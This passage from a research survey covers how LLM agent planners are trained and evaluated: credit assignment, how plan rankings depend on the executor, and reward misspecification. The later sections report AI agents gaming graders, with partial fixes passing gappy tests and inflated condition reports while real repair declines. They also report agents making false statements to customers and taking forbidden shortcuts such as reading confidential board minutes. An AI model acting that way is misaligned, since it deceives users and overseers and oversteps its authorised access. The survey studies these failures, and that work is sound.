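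Suppose the agent finds the apple and heats it, but then leaves it on a countertop and fails, earning a reward of 0. The critic predicts a reward of 0.5 at the start, 0.8 once the agent has the apple and 0.9 once the apple is hot. The progress in the three segments is therefore 0.3, 0.1 and −0.9. If the critic also predicted 0.5 just before the first action, that action gets a credit of $0.8-0.5=0.3$, whereas a label on the whole run would have penalised it.

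The subgoal "find an apple" does not get the same protection. With $\lambda=0.95$, the value Peng and colleagues use, its credit is $0.3+0.95\times0.1-0.95^2\times0.9=-0.42$, so it still takes much of the blame for the failure at the end. A lower $\lambda$ would protect it better but would make its credit depend more on the critic's predictions.

Peng and colleagues prove that when $\lambda=1$ and the critic is perfect, their estimator is unbiased and the credit it gives to actions has no more variance than it would with a standard estimator that ignores subgoals. Neither condition holds exactly in the experiments.

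HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. The best earlier method in the comparison, GiGPO, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. GiGPO gives credit to individual steps by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state.

Some of this lead comes from asking the agent to write subgoals at all. With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GiGPO rose from 86.7% to 91.1% when it used HiPER's prompt, closing about half of the gap to HiPER's 95.3%. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, rose from 68.2% to 81.3% with the same prompt.

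HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward each time the agent keeps its subgoal, so that the agent doesn't stay with one subgoal for the whole task. Without this penalty, HiPER succeeded in only 76.6% of tasks, a lower rate than PPO with the same prompt. Any penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 raised its success rate above 90%. Peng and colleagues did not test PPO with the penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from dividing the credit.

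### When a later stage hides the plan's merit

A good plan can still get a low reward because of something that happens after the agent has carried it out. Agents that answer questions often have a planner, which decides which searches and calculations to run, and a writer, which produces the answer from the results. A reward based on the final answer can therefore penalise a good plan because the writer misread the results, or reward a bad plan because the writer guessed well.

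*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) describes an agent that had to find the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looked up the weather in Beijing but made up the figures for Shanghai. A language model that judged the agent's answer accepted it. When the model instead judged whether the agent had made all the necessary tool calls, it detected the missing search for Shanghai.

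RLTR trains only the planner and rewards it based on whether its sequence of tool calls is complete. A language model checks the sequence several times, and the reward is the share of checks in which it judges the sequence complete. RLTR also deducts points for repeated or faulty calls and gives −1 to an attempt in the wrong format.

To compare the two rewards, Li and colleagues labelled 925 attempts by hand, and Qwen3-235B scored the same attempts with each reward. The completeness reward agreed with the human labels in 74.59% of cases and the final-answer reward in 65.30%. Both figures depend on how well Qwen3-235B judges attempts. RLTR's training used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose accuracy may differ.

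The completeness reward's advantage is also less clear than it looks. F1, which combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of good attempts that were approved, was 84.64% for the completeness reward and 76.17% for the final-answer reward. If F1 refers to approvals of good attempts, as is usual, these figures imply that people had labelled at least 70% of the attempts as good. Approving everything would then have been at least 70% accurate, which is better than the final-answer reward and less than five points below the completeness reward. The figures also imply that the completeness reward correctly rejected only about 42 attempts, compared with 91 for the final-answer reward. The completeness reward was more accurate overall because it rejected far fewer good attempts.

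RLTR nevertheless improved the final answers. On 855 factual questions in Chinese that required tools, an 8-billion-parameter planner trained with RLTR and paired with an untrained writer answered 51.6% correctly, compared with 45.2% for an agent that learned both stages together from a reward for the final answer. The two methods differ in both what they train and what they reward, so the improvement could come from either. Under supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, training the planner alone gave 44.4% and training both stages together gave 41.4%. This suggests that separating the stages helps by itself.

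*Plan Before Search* rewards the final answer and, when the answer earns nothing, gives a smaller reward for following the plan. GRPO can then learn even from a group in which every answer fails, because attempts that worked through their planned questions score higher than those that didn't. On questions that require several searches, removing the plan reward lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 1.7 percentage points for one 3-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for another.

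An agent can also earn the extra reward by following a bad plan. When the researchers removed the reward's limit on word overlap, the agent began copying its plan into its thoughts word for word, and training collapsed after about 90 steps.

### Are outcome labels inherently weaker?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that labeling each step has less of an advantage over labeling the whole run than the discussion above might suggest. Under standard assumptions about the data, learning from only the total reward needs at most polynomially more data than learning from a reward for every step, as the number of steps grows. Many researchers had expected a much larger gap because they thought learning from totals required data that covers whole sequences of actions.

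The idea is to find step scores that add up to the observed total in each run, then train on them as if they were real step labels. In the coffee-machine example, some plans mention the fridge but not the coffee machine, and others mention only the coffee machine. Comparing the results of all four combinations shows that only the fridge step matters, even though every label was for a whole plan. The data contained this information, but DPO used it poorly because it treats every token equally. Jia and colleagues likewise suggest that if step labels work better in practice, the training algorithm is probably the cause.

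They also prove that when an agent can finish the task from any point, step scores like those in IPR can replace human step labels, provided they measure progress. The right score is the advantage, $A^\mu(s,a)$, which is how much an action raises the expected outcome when some fixed agent $\mu$ takes over afterwards. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected outcome reward of agent $\pi$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

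Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, an agent that maximises its total advantage also maximises its outcome reward. Maximising the sum of success rates does not guarantee this, because an agent that stays for ten steps in a situation with an 80% chance of success would score 8, more than an agent that finishes the task in two steps.

The "polynomially more" data in the theorem can still be a lot. If the amount of data grew with the square of the number of steps, for instance, a 20-step task would need 400 times as much. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible step scores the learner considers includes the right one.

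The coverage assumption may be the hardest to meet. The data must include, often enough, the situations a better agent would encounter and the actions it would take. For a language agent that can't see into closed cabinets, the situation includes everything it has read so far, so two runs that search the same cabinets in a different order may never share a situation. Covering every situation then becomes nearly as hard as covering every sequence of actions. Plans can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a planner always writes the coffee-machine step together with the fridge step, no algorithm can use the outcomes to tell their effects apart, and the developer has to add plans that contain only one of them.

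## How the ranking depends on who carries out the plan

Even if a developer knew exactly how much each step contributed, that knowledge would apply only to the executor that produced the runs. The fifth premise, that this executor resembles the one that will use the plan, is often false. Scoring plans takes many runs, so developers tend to score them with a small model and then give them to larger models or to people.

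### How two plans can swap ranks

Suppose a developer compares two plans for the apple task. The short plan is to find an apple, heat it and put it on the dining table. The detailed plan lists every surface and container to search in a fixed order, reminds the executor to open closed doors and spells out the form of each command. These average rewards are invented:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
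|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Short plan | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Detailed plan | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The weak executor needs the detailed plan because it leaves containers unopened and mistypes commands. The strong executor usually succeeds with either plan, but the detailed plan's fixed order sometimes takes it through ten empty cabinets before the fridge, and it runs out of steps.

The weak executor also produces more labels, because fewer of its comparisons are ties. With five runs of each plan, the detailed plan ranks first in 75% of the weak executor's comparisons and the short plan in 9%, with ties in the other 16%. With the strong executor, the short plan ranks first in 46% and the detailed plan in 11%, with ties in 43%. If a developer makes 100 comparisons with each executor and pools the results, the detailed plan ranks first in about 86 pairs and the short plan in about 56. The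 planner would learn to write detailed plans, even though half of the comparisons came from an executor that does better without the detail.

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, found signs of such swaps on 158 hard tasks from the website benchmark WebArena. They had a planner write each plan as a numbered sequence, a checklist, pseudocode or a narrative, and ran each format five times per task. With GPT-4.1-mini as the planner throughout, their percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of successes in 790 runs:

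| Executor | Sequence | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 31 | 29 | 32 |

Narratives did best with GPT-4.1-mini, and sequences did best with Gemini. Qwen solved the most tasks at least once with checklists, so Zambrano and colleagues conclude that checklists suit it. But it solved those tasks less consistently, and its total successes were no higher than with pseudocode or narratives. The other differences are uncertain too, since each count comes from only 7 to 17 solved tasks.

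### Meta Plan Optimization from 3B to 72B

Meta Plan Optimization (MPO) ranks its plans by Llama-3.1-8B's results alone. To see whether the planner also helps other executors, Xiong and colleagues gave its plans to five Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The 3B model did worse with the plans than without them. The medium-sized models benefited most, and the 72B model benefited less.

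Xiong and colleagues suggest that the 3B model follows instructions too poorly to use a plan, while the 72B model already plans well on its own. The 72B model also has less room to improve. Either way, whether there is a gain, and how large it is, depends on the model that carries out the plan.

The size experiment compares MPO's plans with no plan, so it doesn't show whether the plans would rank differently with a 3B model carrying them out. The earlier comparison of three planners gives more direct evidence about ranking. MPO's planner came first with all three executors, and the other two planners swapped places only with GPT-4o in ALFWorld, by a margin of two tasks. The ranking of planners therefore transferred well among executors that can use a plan at all.

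Plans can help another executor more than the one used to select them. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, MPO's plans raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 41.0 to 79.9 out of 100, a gain of 38.9 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which was used to select the plans, gained 23.8 points.

Where the plan appears in the executor's context also matters. Xiong and colleagues normally put it in the task instruction. When they put the same plans in the executor's thoughts instead, GPT-4o's ALFWorld score fell from 93.3 to 85.1. The score of a Llama model fine-tuned on demonstrations fell from 81.3 to 25.4, far below the 71.6 it reached without a plan. Its training data had no plans in that position, so inserting them there may have disrupted how it usually works. The executor therefore includes the prompt and the surrounding program as well as the model, and a plan that helps in one setup can do harm in another with the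 same model.

### EAGLET: scoring each plan with two executors

EAGLET, the planner-training method from *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (October 2025), is designed to avoid dependence on one executor by using two. Both are versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The "novice" has no agent training, and the "expert" was trained by reinforcement learning with GiGPO. Because they share an architecture and their original training, they differ mainly in how well they do the tasks.

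In EAGLET, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1, first writes plans from successful demonstrations. Each of the two executors then attempts the task once with the plan and once without it. EAGLET discards the plan if either executor scores lower with it, and fine-tunes the planner on the rest. This filter replaces the manual checks in MPO.

The filter is unreliable because it compares only one run with the plan to one run without it. Suppose each executor succeeds in half of its runs, with or without the plan. Each then has a 25% chance of succeeding without the plan and failing with it, so the filter discards 44% of harmless plans. A plan that lowers both executors' success rates from 50% to 30% still passes 42% of the time. The filter improves the mix of plans, but it does not guarantee that any one of them is harmless.

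In the second stage, the planner learns through GRPO, with eight plans per task in each group. For an executor $e$, let $r_e(p)$ be the reward with plan $p$ and $r_e(\varnothing)$ the reward without a plan. If the executor takes $m$ steps with the plan and $n$ without it, the gain reward is

$$R_e(p)=\mathbf{1}\big[r_e(p)>r_e(\varnothing)\big]\,(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m},\qquad \alpha=0.2 .$$

EAGLET adds the gain rewards of the two executors, plus 1 point if the plan has the right format.

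A case from the paper shows the size of these numbers. GPT-4.1 had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, it heated a mug instead, declared the task complete again and again, and failed at the limit of 30 steps. With EAGLET's plan, it found a cup and finished in 16 steps. If this had happened to the novice in training, the novice's gain reward would have been

$$1\times1.2^{\,30-16}\approx12.8 .$$

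Suppose the expert solves the same task in 25 steps without a plan and in 8 steps with it. Its reward stays at 1, so its gain reward is $0\times1.2^{17}=0$. On any task with a reward of 0 or 1, a plan gets no gain reward from an executor that already succeeds without it, however many steps the plan saves.

A plan that makes the expert fail also gets a reward of 0 from the expert. EAGLET's filter tries to exclude such plans from the first stage, but reinforcement learning does not penalise them. If two plans help the novice equally and one of them makes the expert fail, they get the same reward.

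The factor for saved steps can also outweigh success. Suppose the novice fails without a plan, and three of four plans let it succeed, in 10, 16 and 25 steps. If the expert contributes nothing, the gain rewards are 38.3, 12.8, 2.5 and 0. GRPO's scores are then about 1.64, −0.04, −0.72 and −0.88. Training would lower the probability of the 25-step plan almost as strongly as that of the plan that failed. In the paper's tests, values of $\alpha$ above 0.2 lowered the average reward, which fits this calculation.

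### Does the second executor help?

The researchers tested EAGLET's plans with several executors on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. These are average rewards over the five test sets:

| Executor | No plan | MPO | EAGLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with GiGPO | 82.8 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

Strong executors gain fewer points because their rewards without a plan are already closer to the maximum. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining gap that the plans close. MPO's plans close 26% of it for Llama-3.1-8B but only 4% for GPT-5. EAGLET's plans close 33% and 23%, respectively, so their benefit shrinks much less with strong executors. GPT-5 also took fewer steps with EAGLET's plans, averaging 9.4, compared with 11.4 without a plan and 11.8 with MPO's.

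EAGLET differs from MPO in more than its second executor, so the researchers also varied the reward while keeping the rest of the method. They tested each planner in ALFWorld with GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training:

| Reward for the planner | Average |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.6 |
| Gain, expert only | 80.0 |
| Completion rate, novice only | 81.5 |
| Gain, two executors from different model families | 82.5 |
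| Gain, novice only | 82.7 |
| Gain, three related executors | 83.4 |
| Gain, novice and expert (EAGLET) | 84.0 |

Replacing EAGLET's reward with the novice's plain completion rate lowers the average from 84.0 to 81.5. This change removes both the comparison with no plan and the second executor. The novice-only gain reward, which keeps the comparison, gives an average between those two figures, which suggests that each component contributes a little over one point. This estimate is rough because one point is about three of the 274 test tasks.

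The choice of executor mattered at least as much as the reward formula. With the expert as the only executor, reinforcement learning added almost nothing. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* attributes this partly to sparse rewards, since the expert solves most tasks without help and a plan can rarely improve the result. It also argues that a capable executor succeeds despite bad plans and so rewards them, but that is a weakness of using the plain completion rate as the reward. Under the gain reward, a bad plan earns credit from the expert only when the expert happens to fail without it and succeed with it.

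The paper also reports that EAGLET needs about an eighth as much training, since its planner trains for about 50 iterations and a GiGPO executor for about 400. However, EAGLET needs a GiGPO executor to score its plans, so the reduction applies only to a developer who already has one.

### When a person carries out the plan

The fifth premise is tested harder when people carry out the plans. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) built an interface called Planorama, in which 126 users answered 300 math problems and multi-fact trivia questions with the help of plans from language models. For each question, a user picked the more helpful-looking of two plans, then received one of the two at random. The user saw its steps one at a time and worked with a calculator or a web search tool under a 180-second limit. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions.

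Because chance decided which plan a user got, differences in results reflect the plans and the users' skill. To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams. In this model, the probability that user $j$ answers correctly with plan $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)\big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the user's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time taken on correct answers. Both plans belong to the same question, so the plan with the lower difficulty is the one that helped more.

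Balepur and colleagues then checked how often other signals picked that plan. Guessing would be right half of the time.

| Signal | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models' preferences | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent with the plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

No signal was accurate. The percentages are consistent with 150 questions in each domain. If that is the number, chance would typically move each figure by about four points, which makes the users' preferences hard to distinguish from guessing. The agent's 62.7% on trivia is probably better than guessing, but the agent still favoured the wrong plan on more than a third of the questions.

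These figures somewhat understate the signals' accuracy, because each plan was executed only about seven times, which makes the measure of what helped noisy. If two plans have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, seven runs of each rank them correctly about 77% of the time, counting a tie as half right. Even a perfect judge would then agree with the measured ranking only about 77% of the time, and the signals fall well short of that too.

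Balepur and colleagues also tested whether users know which plan helps them personally, even if the majority choice doesn't help everyone. Because plans were assigned at random, they could compare users who got the plan they had picked with users who got the other one. The two groups had mostly the same accuracy and speed.

Some flaws appeared only when someone carried out the plan. One question was about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces began. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but the search tool led one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Users also preferred plans with fewer steps for both trivia and mathematics. Shorter plans helped with trivia, but the number of steps had no clear effect in mathematics.

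Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures with the least helpful plans and found that most came from carrying out a correct step badly, for both people and the agent. Different executors make different mistakes, which may be why the agent's results predicted the users' results so poorly. A stronger agent might not predict them better, because it would more often succeed with both plans, which gives no ranking. The study used short questions, so it remains open whether agents predict human success better on longer tasks.

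### When the executor is still learning

Even with a single executor, the ranking can change during training. Suppose the weak executor in the invented table gradually becomes as capable as the strong one. The detailed plan wins at first, but the short plan wins later, so a planner trained on the early labels learns a preference that no longer holds. Meanwhile, the executor is adapting to plans that keep changing.

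*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated robots. The planner chooses a subgoal every few steps, such as a position for the robot's gripper, and the executor moves towards it. As the executor learns, the same subgoal leads to a different state and a different reward, so old records of what a subgoal achieved go out of date.

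Their method, DIPPER, trains the planner with DPO on pairs of subgoal sequences instead of on these shifting rewards. To label a pair, DIPPER counts how many segments of each sequence ended with the robot within a small distance of the final goal, and the sequence with the higher count is labeled as chosen. Singh and colleagues argue that because the recorded states are fixed, the label no longer depends on the executor and the planner has a stable target.

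A label stays the same once the states are recorded, so the target doesn't move. But the label still depends on the executor as it was when it produced those states. A subgoal sequence may have lost because the gripper could not yet close properly, and the label will still count against it after the gripper can. DIPPER limits the problem by adding new sequences throughout training.

It also brings the current executor back in through a second term, which discourages subgoals that the executor can't reach. Let $V_L(s,g)$ be the reward that the current executor can expect when it pursues subgoal $g$ from state $s$, and $V_L^*(s,g)$ the reward that the best possible executor could expect. With $r_t$ as the planner's reward at step $t$ and $\lambda$ as a weight, the ideal planner $\pi_H$ satisfies

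$$\sum_t\beta\log\pi_H(g_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t\Big[r_t-\lambda\big(V_L^*(s_t,g_t)-V_L(s_t,g_t)\big)\Big]-c .$$

The constant $c$ is the same for two sequences that start in the same state with the same goal, so it cancels in DPO. The difference in the inner brackets is the executor's shortfall. A subgoal with a large shortfall becomes less likely, and this penalty shrinks as the executor improves. If $\lambda$ is too large, the planner keeps choosing subgoals that are easy to reach but never complete the task.

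DIPPER did better than the other methods on three manipulation tasks, and removing the shortfall term made it worse. Three older methods beat it on the easier maze task. None of these experiments involved language agents, whose subgoals are sentences. Measuring the distance between a sentence and the resulting state would require another judge.

A more direct remedy is to keep the executor fixed while the planner learns. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language agent in two alternating phases. In the first, the agent writes several plans, carries out each one, and updates only on the text of the plans. In the second, it keeps the plan with the highest reward, attempts the task several times with it, and updates only on the actions. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reached a success rate of 92.1% on ALFWorld and 84.1% on WebShop. Updating on plans and actions at the same time gave lower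 rates of 85.3% and 74.8%.

The executor in HiMAC is not fully fixed, because the same model plans and acts, so an update to its planning can also change its actions. HiMAC also scores each plan with a single run at temperature zero, and the reward from that run can differ from the plan's average reward. Still, the drop of 7 to 9 points suggests that learning to plan and act simultaneously hurts performance.

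Alternation can also fail, as Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *JoMoHa* when they alternated between training a model and improving its harness, the program that supplies its prompts and tools. The two became less and less compatible, and performance declined. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the executor frozen, as MPO and EAGLET do. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, took this approach with web agents and raised average success from 27.4% to 35.1% by training only a 7-billion-parameter planner. The planner is then fitted to that executor, so upgrading the executor later may require new comparisons.

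### Three meanings of "better"

Plan value is defined for a particular executor, so comparing two plans requires specifying an executor or a rule for combining values across several executors. $Q_e(p)$ denotes the plan value of $p$ with executor $e$.

The narrowest claim is that plan $p_1$ is **better for one executor** $e$ than plan $p_2$, or $Q_e(p_1)>Q_e(p_2)$. In the invented table, the detailed plan is better for the weak executor and the short plan is better for the strong one. MPO's labels support only this narrow claim, for Llama-3.1-8B, and using them more widely requires tests with other executors.

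A plan can also be **better on average** across the executors that will use it. If $w_e$ is the share of runs by executor $e$, the average for plan $p$ is $\sum_e w_e Q_e(p)$. The detailed plan's value is 0.30 higher than the short plan's with the weak executor and 0.10 lower with the strong one, so its average is higher whenever the weak executor does more than a quarter of the runs. Which plan is better on average can therefore change when users move to a newer model.

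Third, a plan can be **harmful to none**, meaning that $Q_e(p)\ge Q_e(\varnothing)$ for every executor. The short plan meets this condition, but the detailed plan fails it by lowering the strong executor's average from 0.90 to 0.85. This minimum standard can't rank plans by itself, since a plan that changes nothing also meets it. A developer could remove the plans that harm any executor, then choose the remaining plan with the best average.

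EAGLET's filter is meant to capture the third meaning, while its gain reward is closer to the second but counts only improvements. Without the factor for saved steps, the detailed plan would earn an average of 0.565 across the two executors, and the short plan would earn 0.335. The strong executor contributes 0.085 of the detailed plan's 0.565, even though it performs worse overall with that plan, because it occasionally fails without the plan and succeeds with it. Subtracting a point whenever a plan turns a success into a failure would correct this.

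A developer who knows which executor will run doesn't have to settle on one plan for both. If the two executors share the runs equally, giving the weak one the detailed plan and the strong one the short plan yields an average of 0.775, compared with 0.725 for the best single plan. The developer can also match the executor to the type of plan, as Oota and colleagues did. When people will carry out the plans, Planorama's results suggest that the developer has to measure how well people do with them.

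## Whether the reward measures what was wanted

The sixth premise can fail even when the same executor tests a plan and later uses it, because the reward may not measure what the developer wanted. The grader may be wrong, for example when it rejects a software patch that fixes the bug. It may be correct but leave out something that matters, such as whether the agent asked for permission. Or the plan may exploit the grader by changing the evidence the grader uses, as when an agent writes easy tests for its own code.

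Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a τ-bench run with the first two faults. A simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, but the airline's rules didn't allow it. GPT-5 correctly refused, and later offered her a new booking, which the rules did allow. She accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. The database stayed unchanged and the reward was 1. Making the booking would have resulted in a reward of 0, because the grader treated any change to the database as a failure. GPT-5 had also transferred the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer, which didn't affect the reward.

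### Weak methods that pass the tests

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined how coding agents reach a correct result. They studied 1,815 runs of the agent program OpenHands with eight language models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The final patch passed the tests in 1,136 runs.

AgentLens scores the process with fixed rules and no model as judge. A program labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, taking earlier actions into account. For example, reading a file is exploration before the agent has changed anything and verification after the agent has edited that file. The program then merges other passing runs on the same task into a branching map of methods that worked, and compares the run with this map. With every component on a scale from 0 to 100, the score is

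$$q=0.25\,C+0.25\,H+0.18\,S+0.12\,W+0.10\,A+0.10\,O .$$

$C$ is the share of the best-matching method that the run covers. $H$ measures coherence, which falls when the agent backtracks or blindly retries. $S$ is the share of the reference's kinds of work that appear in the run, $W$ measures whether they come in a similar order, and $A$ measures how closely the individual actions align with the map. $O$ is 100 if the patch passed and 0 otherwise.

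Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run with a score below 47 a "Lucky Pass". There were 122 of these, or 10.7% of passing runs:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly organised attempts until one passed | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| A short run with no verification | 19 |
| An unusual but valid method | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

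Only the 41 partial fixes point to faulty tests. In the 66 repeated, unverified or unfocused attempts, the tests may have given the correct result for the patch, but they did not measure how carefully the work was done. The 15 valid methods are false alarms, and excluding them lowers the share to 9.4%.

Ranking the models by the average process score of their passing runs gives a different order from ranking them by how often they passed:

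| Model | Runs passed | Rank by passes | Rank by process | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

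The process ranking stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved, which suggests that GPT-4o did not rise five places just because it solved only easier tasks.

The exact share of Lucky Passes depends on debatable choices. The map comes from passing runs of any quality, so a bad habit that many of them share counts as normal. The cutoff of 47 was the best dividing line between passing and failing runs for a different formula. The score also does not measure luck in the usual sense, which would be how likely the agent is to pass again.

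### Successes that break the rules

In customer service, a poor process can harm someone even when the database ends up correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas ran three models four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 read the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript of each run, then checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. The researchers call a run with full reward and at least one violation a "corrupt success".

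| Agent | Retail, success | Retail, without violations | Airline, success | Airline, without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In the retail domain, Mistral beats Kimi on ordinary success but falls behind when violations are taken into account.

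In one corrupt success, Kimi moved a customer to the correct flight but said that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The customer had asked for the refund to go to a certificate. When the system rejected this, Kimi switched to a gift card without asking. The expected solution also used the gift card, so the run earned full reward.

The authors checked every flagged airline success by hand. They confirmed 34 of 36 for Kimi, 30 of 32 for GPT-5 and 60 of 63 for Mistral, or 124 of 131 in all, so the judge raised few false alarms on these tasks. But the check covered only flagged runs, so it does not show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and any bias towards them would make its lead look larger. Many violations were false statements, so the rates don't show how often agents took forbidden actions.

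### Success without a forbidden action

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured forbidden actions directly in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Each of their 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but can also search the private customer history and a manager's mailbox.

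A rule detects violations by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list of forbidden ones. The model Qwen3-235B reads the record with the forbidden steps removed and judges whether the agent completed the task. A run is a clean success if the agent completed the task and made no forbidden call.

Eight models attempted each task four times. The average rate of clean success, meaning completion without a violation, was 33.70% per task, and 86.18% of tasks had at least one clean success. Most tasks can therefore be completed without a violation, although one clean success in up to 32 runs does not mean that any single model can do so reliably. Of the 89 tasks with no clean success, no model completed 54, and models completed the other 35 only with a violation.

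Completion rates did not show the large differences between models in clean success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of its runs but only 39.9% cleanly. Llama-3.3-70B completed only 62.7% but had a higher clean success rate of 53.3%.

The automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, so these rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The list of forbidden calls can also miss violations its designers did not anticipate. A clean success also depends on Qwen3-235B's verdict on whether the task was completed, and a human audit found problems with the basis for that verdict. Of 20 sampled tasks, six had faulty success criteria, and six failed the check of the permitted route.

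### How a forbidden step becomes part of the chosen plan

In one task, a user wants a summary of the third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. One agent read the report and emailed a summary. Another also opened confidential board minutes and added next quarter's budget plans. Both counted as completing the task.

Suppose a planner writes a plan for each approach. Plan A is to read the report, summarise it and send the summary. Plan B adds a step, "check the board minutes for relevant plans". The grader reads only the summary, which looks more complete with the extra material, so it accepts 90% of summaries with plan B and 80% with plan A. With five runs of each, plan B wins 49% of comparisons, plan A wins 17%, and the rest are ties.

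Plan B is therefore the chosen plan in about three quarters of the preference pairs, and DPO makes the instruction to open the minutes more likely. If this happens in many tasks, the planner learns to look for confidential material in general. Under Pan and colleagues' formula with $\beta=0.1$, fully minimizing the loss would multiply the weight of such plans by about 39,000, though real training stops well before that.

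More runs make this worse. With 100 runs of each plan, plan B wins about 97% of comparisons, because its ten-point lead is real and more runs reduce only chance errors. The forbidden step doesn't average out either. The three models that overstepped in more than half of all runs did so consistently, in 83% to 86% of runs on tasks where they overstepped at least once.

If opening the minutes did not affect the reward, the two plans would win equally often, so training would neither favour nor discourage plan B. Any tendency the planner already had to overstep would therefore remain.

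### Does training on outcomes increase violations?

The three studies above evaluate finished models, so they cannot show whether outcome rewards caused the violations. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on tasks in which breaking a stated rule pays. Let $T$ be all the runs that are possible in a task, $C$ the runs that keep the rules, and $V(\tau)$ the reward of run $\tau$. The tasks satisfy

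$$\max_{\tau\in C}V(\tau)<\max_{\tau\in T\setminus C}V(\tau),$$

so the best run that breaks a rule earns more than the best run that keeps them all. It is always possible to complete the task within the rules.

In one type of task, the agent can process more jobs by making more calls to an outside service than its allowance permits. The grader measured the work correctly but did not account for the allowance, so training on the task reward increased both the amount of real work and the number of violations. When a quarter of the training tasks contained this kind of conflict between the reward and a rule, 97.9% of attempts on this type of task ended up breaking the rule and earning a higher reward than any permitted strategy could.

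In another type, the agent repairs an artifact and publishes a report on its condition, and the reward depends on the report. The agent learned to exploit the grader, and training brought the reported score close to its maximum while actual repair progress declined. After training, the model also committed violations on some tasks where it had committed none before.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules that do not affect the outcome, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. Because the study compares agents trained in different ways, it shows that outcome training leaves such behaviour in place, while Shen's experiments show that outcome training can increase it.

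Neither study trained a planner on preference pairs. Such training creates the same incentive, but these experiments don't show how strong the effect would be. Shen also built the tasks so that violations would earn more reward, and many real tasks may have no such conflict.

### Approving plans before anyone runs them

One alternative is to reward a plan for looking sensible in advance rather than for its result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_t$ that maximises the current reward plus expected later rewards:

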